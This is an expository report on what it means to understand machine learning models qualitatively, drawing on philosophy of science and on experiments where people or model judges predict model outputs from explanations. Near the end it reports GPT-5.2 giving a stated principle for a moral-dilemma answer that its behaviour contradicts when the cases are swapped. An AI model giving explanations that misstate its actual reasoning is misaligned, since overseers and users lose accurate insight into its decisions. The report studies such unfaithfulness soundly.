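# Qualitative understanding of machine learning models: causal reasoning, pictures of mechanisms and analogy

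## What it means to understand a model without following its computations

Qualitative understanding of a machine learning model is the ability to foresee how the model will characteristically behave without performing its calculations. People understand many things this way, including things whose exact behaviour they could never compute. A sailor, for example, expects the boat to lean further when the wind freshens, without solving an equation. Machine learning models are unusual because a computer performs the exact calculation every time the model runs, yet people lack a shorter way to anticipate the result. Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in physics, where a theory can be exact but hard to reason with, and one of their criteria for understanding also applies, with some changes, to neural networks.

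### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one simple operation. A unit of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the products together with one further number (a bias), and passes the sum through a fixed rule. A common rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone. For inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ the unit then produces

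$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The number $a$ is the unit's activation. Units form layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Hidden layers are the layers between the input and the output.

This arithmetic is not specific to any task. The network's parameters, which are its weights and biases, start out largely random, and training adjusts them. A program gives the network an example with a known answer and measures the output's error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of these steps the outputs are mostly right, and no person has chosen any individual weight.

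A common textbook exercise is to build a network that reads handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the network takes 784 brightness values as inputs. With 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, one for each digit, it has 784 × 100 weights and 100 biases in the hidden layer and 100 × 10 weights and 10 biases in the output layer, for a total of 79,510 parameters. Classifying one image takes 79,400 multiplications. A person doing one every ten seconds with a pencil would need about 220 hours. Large language models, which produce text one word or piece of a word at a time, are much bigger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses roughly 32 billion of them to produce each word or piece of a word. At the same pace, a person would need about ten thousand years to calculate one.

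Someone who finished the 220 hours would know the network's answer for one image but would hardly be better at guessing its answer for the next. One strict standard in machine learning does equate understanding with following the whole process. *Training Experimentally Robust and Interpretable Binarized Regression Models Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2021) counts a model as "simulatable" if a user can internalise its entire prediction process. A model with a handful of non-zero parameters can realistically meet this standard, but the digit network already fails it, so if anyone understands that network, they do so in some other sense.

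### The criterion of intelligibility

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003, published in *Synthese* in 2005), the philosophers de Regt and Dieks proposed a criterion for when a scientific theory is intelligible. A theory, in at least one of its representations, is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without exact calculation. De Regt restated the criterion in his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, and Höhl's *Scientific Understanding* (2024) sets it out in full.

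The word "representations" allows for one theory having several forms, some easier to think with than others. In *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) recall Erwin Schrödinger's complaint that matrix mechanics, the abstract algebraic form of quantum theory, could not be visualised. His own wave equation made the same predictions in a form that many physicists found easier to picture.

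"Qualitatively characteristic consequences" are directions of change, thresholds and typical patterns rather than particular values. A person "recognises" one by seeing that it follows, without working through a derivation. Höhl reports that de Regt treats this as a trained intuition, a judgement whose grounds the person cannot fully state and which becomes reliable through practice in an environment with stable regularities.

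"Without exact calculation" allows rough reasoning, including looking at an equation and noticing which term will dominate. But people must still recognise the consequences themselves, rather than have someone else calculate them. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. Its users would always have the right answer without calculating, but they would not recognise any consequences for themselves, and Krenn and colleagues expect that scientists would remain dissatisfied. The paper describes AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, as an oracle of this kind.

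The words "to scientists in a given context" make intelligibility a relation between a theory and a person. An explanation connects a theory to a phenomenon, but understanding, as de Regt and colleagues put it, always involves the person who understands as well. Whether that person can use a theory depends on skills and background knowledge, which vary between disciplines and periods. For Lord Kelvin, the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. The test suited physicists of the mid-nineteenth century, many of whom reasoned fluently with such models, but it failed as a general requirement when quantum theory arrived. Werner Heisenberg held that theories nobody can visualise may also provide understanding.

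Although understanding is relative in this way, a person meets the criterion by getting consequences right, not by feeling that things are clear. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski, whose work de Regt and colleagues summarise, describes an "illusion of depth of understanding", in which people have the "Aha!" experience without a reliable grasp of the subject. De Regt also does not count the feeling as evidence of understanding.

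*Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, Lawler's review of de Regt's book, points out that de Regt's criterion for intelligibility, recognising a theory's consequences, is offered only as a sufficient condition, so a scientist who fails it might still find the theory intelligible in another way. Lawler adds that recognising consequences seems to be a sign of intelligibility rather than what makes a theory intelligible. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (Newman, 2012) makes a similar complaint about de Regt's wider account, which helps to identify when someone understands but leaves open what understanding is. Newman gives the example of a person who can follow the explanation of why an aeroplane stays up, from air flow to pressure to lift, but can't derive anything new from the theory. Newman argues that this person still understands why the plane flies.

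The example is a weaker objection to the qualitative wording than to a demand for derivations. Someone who follows the explanation of lift should at least expect less lift when the plane slows down, and if they can't infer that, it is hard to say what they have understood. Newman anticipates this reply and answers that real scientific explanations are often too complex for such easy inferences. The objection about what understanding consists in still stands, but it is only a limited problem for the study of neural networks if "qualitative understanding" means only the ability to foresee what will happen. Whether that ability requires an explanation is a separate dispute.

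### Heating a gas in a closed container

The kinetic theory of gases treats a gas as a very large number of molecules in constant random motion, and pressure as the combined effect of their impacts on the container walls. Heating a gas in a rigid, sealed container makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls more often and harder, and the pressure rises. This reasoning uses no equations, and a schoolchild can apply it to new cases. Pumping in more gas raises the pressure because more molecules hit the walls. Squeezing the container also raises it, because each molecule travels a shorter distance between impacts.

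The ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, gives numbers for the same cases, where $p$ is pressure, $V$ volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $R$ a constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. With $V$ and $n$ fixed, warming the gas from 300 to 360 kelvin raises the pressure by a fifth. A short derivation connects the informal story to the law. A molecule of mass $m$ that bounces at speed $v$ between two walls a distance $L$ apart hits each wall $v/2L$ times a second and delivers a momentum of $2mv$ at each hit, for an average force of $mv^2/L$. The speed is squared because a faster molecule hits the wall both more often and harder. Temperature is proportional to the average of $mv^2$, so at fixed volume, pressure is proportional to temperature.

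The informal reasoning is not enough to predict the outcome when two tendencies oppose each other. If a gas's absolute temperature and its container's volume both increase by a tenth, the molecules hit the walls harder but have more room. We can't tell from this picture whether the pressure rises or falls, but we can calculate from the ideal gas law that it stays the same.

This example combines causal reasoning, a picture of a mechanism, and an analogy with something already understood. The reasoning is causal because heat changes the speed of the molecules, speed changes the impacts, and the reasoner can imagine altering any link in the chain and follow what happens next. It is also visual, since most people who reason this way picture a box with particles flying about in it, and can more or less see that a smaller box means more frequent hits. Finally, it relies on an analogy with balls,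 because nobody has watched a molecule hit a wall but everyone knows that a ball thrown harder lands with a harder blow. This report examines the use of these three routes to qualitative understanding on neural networks. They correspond roughly to appeal to causes, visualisability and unification, which, by Lawler's account, de Regt ranks first among the qualities that make theories usable. The match is weakest between analogy and unification, which means bringing many phenomena under one pattern, though de Regt and colleagues report the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that analogies are one way to achieve it.

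Each route can also mislead. Real balls in a box lose energy at every bounce and end up on the floor, so someone who took the analogy too literally would expect a sealed can of gas to lose its pressure overnight. Drawings of gases usually show the molecules close together, but in ordinary air they are about ten molecule-widths apart. The causal chain from heat to pressure holds only while the walls are fixed; under a freely moving piston, the gas expands instead. Physicists know where each route stops being reliable because they can check it against the gas law and measurements.

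### From a physical theory to a trained network

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes understanding how a model works from using the model to understand something in the world. Sullivan's example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, in which two kinds of counter move to the nearest free square whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind, and the board ends up segregated. Anyone can understand this procedure completely, but it explains actual neighbourhoods only if there is evidence that such preferences drive people's moves. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Sullivan also argues that a neural network whose workings are obscure can still help people understand a phenomenon if there is good evidence linking the two. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) similarly distinguishes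 a network's accuracy, which is its match with reality and requires no interpretation, from the match between the network and a person's interpretation of it, which depends on capturing the network's internal mechanism. The question here is only whether a person understands the network, and a person may understand a network perfectly well even if it is wrong about the world.

De Regt's *Scientific Understanding: Truth or Dare?* makes it easy to replace the gas with a network, because it identifies understanding with a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a target system behaves. Under the adapted criterion, a trained network is intelligible to a person, in a context, if that person can recognise characteristic features of its behaviour without running it or working out its outputs. The features might be the kinds of input on which it errs, or how its answer shifts when someone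 changes the input or a part inside the network.

Physicists have the kinetic theory, which people wrote for other people to use, but no theory comes with the network. Its list of 79,510 parameters is complete and exact but nearly useless for reasoning. Somebody has to construct a better representation, and it may not be faithful, that is, it may not match what the network does. Intuition gained through practice is also less dependable than in physics. Molecules behave as they did in Kelvin's day, but developers retrain and replace their models, sometimes within months, and an intuition built on one version may not carry over to the next.

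We can still predict some of the digit network's behaviour without calculating anything. Each hidden unit has a separate weight for each of the 784 pixels, and nothing in the arithmetic records which pixels are neighbours. If someone scrambled the pixels of every training and test image in the same fixed way, people could no longer read the digits, but the network should learn them about as well as before, because scrambling only changes the order of its inputs. If the network instead trained on ordinary, centred digits and was then tested on digits shifted several pixels to the left, errors should become much more common, because the ink would fall on pixels with different weights. Both qualitative predictions follow from the network's layout and would hold for almost any set of weights that training might produce, so they don't explain how this particular network tells a 4 from a 9.

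A person can also predict the network's output more easily, without any idea of how it works. Someone who knows only that the network is right 98 times in 100 can look at a clearly written 7, predict the output "7", and nearly always be correct, relying on their own knowledge of digits and the network's track record. Researchers who ask people to predict a model's output have to separate this kind of success from the kind that depends on understanding the model itself, and they can do so most clearly with images that the network gets wrong.

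## Whether understanding requires an explanation

Many philosophers of science hold that people understand a phenomenon only if they have an explanation of it. On this view, someone who can predict what a neural network will do but has no true explanation of its behaviour does not understand it. Peter Lipton argued against this view in his 2009 essay "Understanding without Explanation", and philosophers have since extended the dispute to machine learning.

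### Lipton's four kinds of knowledge

Knowing that something is the case differs from understanding why. In an earlier paper, *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Lipton gives the example of an honest expert who tells you that your hard disc is badly fragmented. You now have good reason to believe it, but you don't know why it happened. An explanation would give you further knowledge, and the 2009 essay lists four kinds: knowledge of causes, of necessity (why the thing had to happen), of possibility (how it might have gone otherwise) and of unification (how it fits together with other things). Lipton identifies understanding with this knowledge and not with the explanation that supplies it, so people could gain the same understanding in other ways.

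Lipton's example for causes is the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts one way against the stars, but about every two years it appears to move backwards for some weeks. Someone who turns the handle of an orrery can see that this happens when the Earth, on its faster inner orbit, overtakes Mars, but may be unable to put the cause into words. Lipton thinks an explanation has to be explicit, so this person has tacit understanding but no explanation. A scientist who is expert at running a complicated machine may likewise know what causes what inside it without being able to describe it.

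Lipton's example of understanding necessity is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. If heavier bodies fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one would hold it back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is also a single, heavier body, so it should fall faster. It cannot do both, so Galileo concludes that acceleration does not depend on mass. Galileo gives no cause, but Lipton holds that the argument lets people understand why the conclusion must be true.

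The example for possibility is a boxing match in which the better boxer has agreed to lose in the tenth round, but a lucky punch knocks him out in the fifth. In Lipton's view, a spectator who knows only about the agreement still partly understands the result, because the boxer would have lost anyway.

For unification, Lipton draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who observed that physicists learn from model problems such as the inclined plane and come to see new problems as similar to old ones without having a rule for the similarity. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) takes another analogy from the same essay, Darwin's comparison of natural selection to the work of animal breeders. Readers already knew that breeders change a stock by choosing which animals reproduce, so they could see what would follow if something other than a breeder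 determined which animals reproduced.

### Replies to Lipton

Strevens (2013) argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Grasping requires more than knowing, so someone who knows Newton's laws, and knows from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, does not yet understand Kepler's laws if they don't see how the entailment works.

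Strevens replies to the orrery case that people can grasp explanations they can't articulate. Galileo's argument relies on the listener's intuition that a rope between two bodies makes no difference to how they fall. If that intuition is part of the correct physical explanation, the listener has implicitly grasped some of that explanation; otherwise, they only have the impression of understanding. The boxing spectator has the wrong explanation.

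The reply about the orrery makes the disagreement largely about the word "explanation". If an explanation can be wordless, anyone with tacit knowledge of causes has one, and Lipton could accept that while using the word differently. The boxing match is a more serious problem, because the spectator would have predicted the winner for a good reason but still been wrong about why he won. So being able to predict an outcome doesn't guarantee understanding why it happened.

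Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, grants that Lipton's cases involve real understanding but argues that explanation remains the ideal. His Superior Explanation Thesis is that for any way of understanding something without an explanation, there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would give the same understanding and more. "Reasonably good" rules out superhumanly demanding explanations. In the orrery case, Khalifa imagines a second person who can do everything the first can with the model and can also give a running commentary. The second person also knows which words refer to which causes, but this extra knowledge doesn't obviously help anyone foresee where Mars will go next.

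Galileo's case is a better test. The Newtonian explanation is that gravity pulls on a body with a force proportional to its mass, $F = mg$, while the body's resistance to acceleration is also proportional to its mass, so the mass cancels:

$$a = \frac{F}{m} = \frac{mg}{m} = g.$$

Galileo's argument gives the wrong answer if gravity is replaced by an electric field that pulls on two equally charged balls, of one and two kilograms, with a force of two newtons each. The light ball accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the heavy one at 1. Someone who had only Galileo's argument could reason that if heavier balls accelerate more slowly, tying on the light ball should speed the heavy one up, but the pair is heavier still and should be slower, so acceleration can't depend on mass. In fact the pair accelerates at 4/3, faster than the heavy ball, because it has twice the charge as well as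 more mass, and the argument depends on the assumption that only mass matters. Someone with the explanation would see immediately that an electric force is not proportional to mass, so mass doesn't cancel out. In this case Khalifa's thesis holds, and the additional understanding lets people predict more.

Khalifa describes such cases as some evidence for the thesis, not proof. The thesis also assumes that a manageable explanation exists. The explanation for falling bodies fits on one line. For the network that recognizes handwritten digits, the full calculation is correct but too demanding for a person to follow, and whether a much shorter correct explanation exists is an open question.

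Höhl rejects all four of Lipton's cases. One of her objections is that if people can't make any of their understanding explicit, neither they nor anyone else can check that they have it. She compares two scientists who get an equally clear signal from the same laser system. Bob found the right mirror positions by trying many others, whereas Amy knows that these positions bring the light beams into phase, so that they reinforce one another. Höhl is right that Amy understands more, but we could also find this out without an explanation in words, by asking both of them to predict what will happen to the signal if the wavelength changes. Amy can work out that the mirrors will probably need to move, while Bob has to start trying positions again.

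### Understanding opaque models without true explanations

Páez applied Lipton's routes to machine learning because true explanations of opaque models seemed out of reach. Philosophers traditionally take explanation to be factive, which means that an explanation must be true. Otherwise phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, would count as explaining combustion. Páez argues that nobody can meet this requirement for a deep neural network, because people cannot trace its successes and failures to particular causal paths through its hidden layers. The requirement for understanding may be less strict. Some philosophers require only the central claims behind it to be true, and Catherine Elgin holds that useful falsehoods are an essential part of it. An underground map, for instance, gets distances and the positions of tunnels wrong, but passengers can rely on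 it because the lines, stations and interchanges are right.

Páez therefore suggests that researchers in explainable AI should aim at understanding and use whatever produces it. Several existing methods correspond to Lipton's routes to understanding. Some programs let users manipulate a model by changing its inputs and watching how its decisions change. Caruana and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a medical model should show doctors the most similar cases from its training data, so that they can reason by analogy. Páez puts most trust in simpler models that approximate the opaque one, provided users know where the approximation fails.

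Páez is much less confident about manipulation. He writes that someone who only changes inputs and observes outputs can form generalisations with "a very weak inductive base", and that real reasoning about what would happen in other circumstances requires knowing how the model works. Suppose a user of the digit network erases the pixels in the top stroke of a 7 one at a time, restoring each before erasing the next, and the answer stays "7" throughout. The user might conclude that the stroke doesn't matter, although erasing all of it at once could well change the answer to "1". Checking every pair of the 784 pixels would take 306,936 trials for a single image, and checking every set of three would take about 80 million. A user who knew that the network responds to the stroke as a whole would not need these trials.

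This restriction is in tension with an earlier passage in the same paper, where Páez calls tinkering with a system an obvious source of causal knowledge. Both can be right about different systems, because tinkering works well on a machine with a few levers whose effects are mostly separate, and badly on a network with hundreds of inputs that act in combination.

### Explanations that a network already contains

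Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021) that true explanations of neural networks are available, because four familiar philosophical accounts of explanation apply to networks as they do to any other phenomenon. Under the oldest account, an explanation is a deduction of what happened from general laws and particular conditions. The digit network's weights, the rule each unit follows and the brightness of each pixel together entail the output "7", and every statement in that deduction is true. The deduction is hard to understand because it is long, but it is still an explanation.

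Páez points out that training involves randomness, but once it is over the weights are fixed, and anyone with a copy of the network can trace every step from image to answer. This is a good answer to the claim that a true explanation is impossible. But people lack a true explanation short enough to grasp. Someone with the full list of multiplications is like Strevens's student, who knows that Newton's laws entail Kepler's but can't see how.

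Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. (Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal processes that produce a network's outputs.) A network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, and these allow a shorter description of the data. The structure that forms inside the network is then an implicit explanation of its behaviour. An extracted explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer match the network's actual activations over a chosen range of inputs. If only the final outputs match, the explanation is just behaviourally faithful.

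Suppose a network takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and outputs $x^2 - y^2$. One explanation is that it squares both numbers and subtracts. Another is that it multiplies their sum by their difference, which gives the same result because $(x+y)(x-y) = x^2 - y^2$. For 5 and 3, both methods output 16, but the first computes 25 and 9 along the way, while the second computes 8 and 2. If the network's intermediate activations are 8 and 2, the squaring explanation is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

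Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks may have memorised answers or may rely on faulty shortcuts, though they cite cases in which researchers found genuine algorithms. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, which they call the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". They argue that mechanistic interpretability could not succeed if this were false. Páez had treated the lack of true explanations as a matter of principle. If networks do have this kind of structure, whether true explanations exist becomes an empirical question. The answer may differ between networks, and researchers can investigate it by intervening on a network's internal parts.

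### Intelligible accounts that are false

De Regt denies that understanding is factive, and his criterion of intelligibility does not mention truth. He argues in *Scientific Understanding: Truth or Dare?* that scientists often understand things through unrealistic theories, and that a skill, unlike knowledge, doesn't have to be true. Höhl reports that, for De Regt, people understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that draws on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent.

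Strevens agrees that scientists learn from models that are literally false, but still holds that understanding requires truth. The ideal gas model sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero. Strevens thinks this should be read as the claim that these forces make no difference to the approximate truth of Boyle's law (that a gas at constant temperature halves in volume when its pressure doubles), and that claim is correct. Creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year can't defend their account in this way. They don't understand the canyon, though they may follow every step of the account and feel that they do.

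Khalifa also requires explanations to be at least approximately true, since conspiracy theories and invisible demons could otherwise explain nearly anything. A doctor who makes a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis misunderstands the patient's symptoms. By this standard de Regt asks for too little, because an account can be intelligible, consistent and fit what people have observed, yet still be what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a "just-so story". The squaring explanation is such a story, although it is easy to think with and always gives the right output. Suppose a fault caps intermediate values at 10. For 5 and 3, someone who believes the squaring explanation will expect 10 − 9 = 1, but the network still outputs 16 because its intermediate values are 8 and 2.

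De Regt could reply that activations are observations too, so an account that gets them wrong does not fit the evidence. This reply is strong for neural networks, because researchers can read every activation exactly. But it only works if they check the account against the network's activations as well as its outputs.

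## Testing understanding by asking people to predict

An account of a neural network can match its activations exactly and still leave a reader unable to predict anything the network will do. Researchers check for this ability with a simulation test, in which they show people an input, ask what the model will output, and compare the prediction with the actual output. The test demands much less than following every step of the calculation, and people can pass it without putting their reasons into words. Lipton's orrery user, for example, could pass a similar test by pointing to where Mars will go next. The test therefore works whether or not understanding requires an explanation.

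### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed tests of this kind in 2017, and Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two versions with careful controls in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person is given both an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a slightly altered input. With the digit network, a person doing forward simulation might see an untidy 4 and predict which digit the network will output. In counterfactual simulation, they might see a 7 and learn that the network classified it correctly, then see the same image without its top stroke and predict the new output.

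To measure whether an explanation helps, researchers compare people's accuracy $A$ with and without it:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}.$$

A negative gain means that the explanation misled people.

People's accuracy without an explanation matters because they can often predict a model's output well by simply giving the correct answer. The digit network is right 98 times in 100, so people who do this predict its output 98% of the time. If they also score 98% with an explanation, the explanation has not improved their predictions, and even a perfect account of the network's mistakes could add only two percentage points.

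Hase and Bansal dealt with this by choosing test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. On 100 such images, someone who always predicts the true digit scores 50%. If they learn from an explanation that the network reads a 4 with a closed top as a 9, and can then predict 15 of the 50 errors without losing any correct predictions, their score rises to 65%. In a counterfactual test, the easy strategy is to predict that the model's answer will stay the same, so Hase and Bansal made it change about half the time.

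Explanations can also reveal the answer, since many include the model's output or a score close to it. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people therefore studied explanations for one set of inputs and predicted the model's output for another.

### Early experiments with people

Hase and Bansal tested how well 32 undergraduates could predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples of a network's behaviour and predicted its output for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again.

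The experiment compared five kinds of explanation, and only two of the twenty estimates reported were clearly positive. LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input by adding up a few weighted features, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points from a baseline of about 71%. Prototype explanations, which show the learned example that the model treats as most similar to the input, raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by almost 10 points from about 63%. Both estimates have a margin of error of about nine points. The twenty estimates come from grouping the same answers in two ways, by type of data and by type of test. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in twenty would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped, so these two results are weak evidence that the explanations helped.

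In one of the failures, the network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One explanation was the word "bittersweet", meaning that sentences containing it would very probably get the same classification. The altered sentence had "teary" in its place, along with other changes, and the network classified it as negative. The explanation gave a condition that was enough for a positive classification, but not whether the classification depended on it, which people needed to know. People saw the various explanations for this sentence, and only 7 of their 13 responses were correct.

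The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated, but did not clearly improve the students' predictions. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, a 2023 paper that used a similar forward test, also found no general benefit from explanations.

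Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, pointed out that practice alone could have improved the students' later predictions in Hase and Bansal's study, because every student predicted first without explanations and then with them. Colin and colleagues instead assigned 1,150 online participants to separate groups. Some saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. Some saw no heatmaps, and others saw heatmaps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the model. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images, without heatmaps.

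The first task used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third round, people who had studied the most useful heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for those without heatmaps and 61% for those with the uninformative ones. The benefit was smaller when the task was to tell apart leaves from two families that laypeople find hard to distinguish. None of the six heatmap methods helped with kit foxes and red foxes, where the model was wrong on half the images in the set.

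Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people which part of an image affects the model's output, but not which feature of that part matters. In the husky task, the location is nearly enough, because a highlighted patch of snow is obviously not part of the dog. But a highlighted patch on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the model responds to the ear's width, its point or its fur. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A standard measure of faithfulness, based on how far the model's score falls when the highlighted pixels are removed, did not predict which heatmaps would help people. A heatmap can therefore be faithful to the model and still not help people extract a rule they can apply to new images.

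### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which might seem easier to learn from than heatmaps or lists of weights. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with yes/no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They chose 50 questions and paired each with seven altered versions. Three language models each wrote one version, and the other four came from set kinds of change:

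- reversing an assumption behind the question;
- replacing a key word, as in changing "car" to "sports car";
- changing a word for quantity or degree, as in "Do all birds fly?" and "Do some birds fly?";
- adding relevant facts, such as that the animal someone wants as a pet is a large wild tiger.

The 28 participants, all volunteers from bachelor's to doctoral level, saw an original question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question. They guessed how GPT-4 would answer the altered question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a reason. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. They had instructions to predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

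| Altered question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity or degree changed | 82% | 84% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth describe the overall gain of two percentage points as modest. Each phase had 100 predictions of each kind, so the gain amounts to about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance or practice. On questions with a reversed assumption, people's predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, even with an explanation.

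The participants' reasons help to explain the small gain. Explanations worked best when they included a criterion that people could apply directly to the altered question. They often helped little when the altered question changed a condition they had not covered. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, because Oscars have a different shape, weight and purpose. In the altered question, someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. That removes the objections about shape and weight but not the one about purpose, and people can't tell from the explanation which objection mattered most.

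Some explanations made predictions worse. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would also call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident when they saw explanations, from 3.21 to 4.38 on average, but their accuracy barely changed. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe that they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

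*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil identified the illusion in 2002. Participants learned a seven-point scale for depth of understanding and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

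Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and says scientists' may not be so different. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, the illusion of understanding may arise partly because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker "works" usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, someone who uses a language model every day may mistake skill at getting good answers for knowledge of how the model produces them.

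Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the illusion in people who had read explanations of an AI model. In a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with the model's prediction of whether the borrower would default. Shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had moved the prediction away from the average. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

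These explanations may encourage the illusion because they give each fact about each applicant a single number. A bad credit record might matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another, depending on the other facts about them. People who have seen its effect in a few cases may think they know its effect in general.

A fall in someone's self-rating doesn't directly measure how well they can predict. A person who can't explain a zipper still knows that pulling the slider up will close it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) also reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can expose the illusion, so a lower rating may partly reflect general caution. Combining a rating with a prediction test is more informative. In Hase and Bansal's experiment and in Hong and Roth's, people's impressions were a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped.

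### Language models as substitutes for people

Testing people is slow and expensive, so many researchers now have language models make the predictions instead. Earlier, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared simpler algorithms with human participants, including those in Hase and Bansal's forward test. If the same explanations help both a substitute and a person, researchers can try thousands of explanations on the substitute before testing people.

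Hong and Roth also gave their altered questions to two model judges, and explanations improved accuracy much more than they had for people. Accuracy rose by about 0.30 for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and 0.15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1, which had less room to improve. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose yes or no.

This difference accounts for a large part of the gain. For one set of GPT-4 explanations and questions, the weaker judge's overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 56.6% to 91.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. On the questions that people also answered, the judges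 agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

The judges also tended to repeat the model's first answer when predicting its answer to the altered question. This is often a reasonable guess, since the answer changed in about 35% to 53% of cases, depending on the kind of alteration. Explanations generally made judges do this less, especially when the first answer was wrong. In those cases, explanations from GPT-4 reduced repetition by 20 to 30 percentage points on questions written by language models, but usually by less than 10 points on the other kinds.

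Model judges have also produced more favourable evidence about language models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients whose records differed in at most two respects. A panel of five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the answers. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues also divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

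$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

By this measure, the explanations achieved 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, its answer was to swerve.

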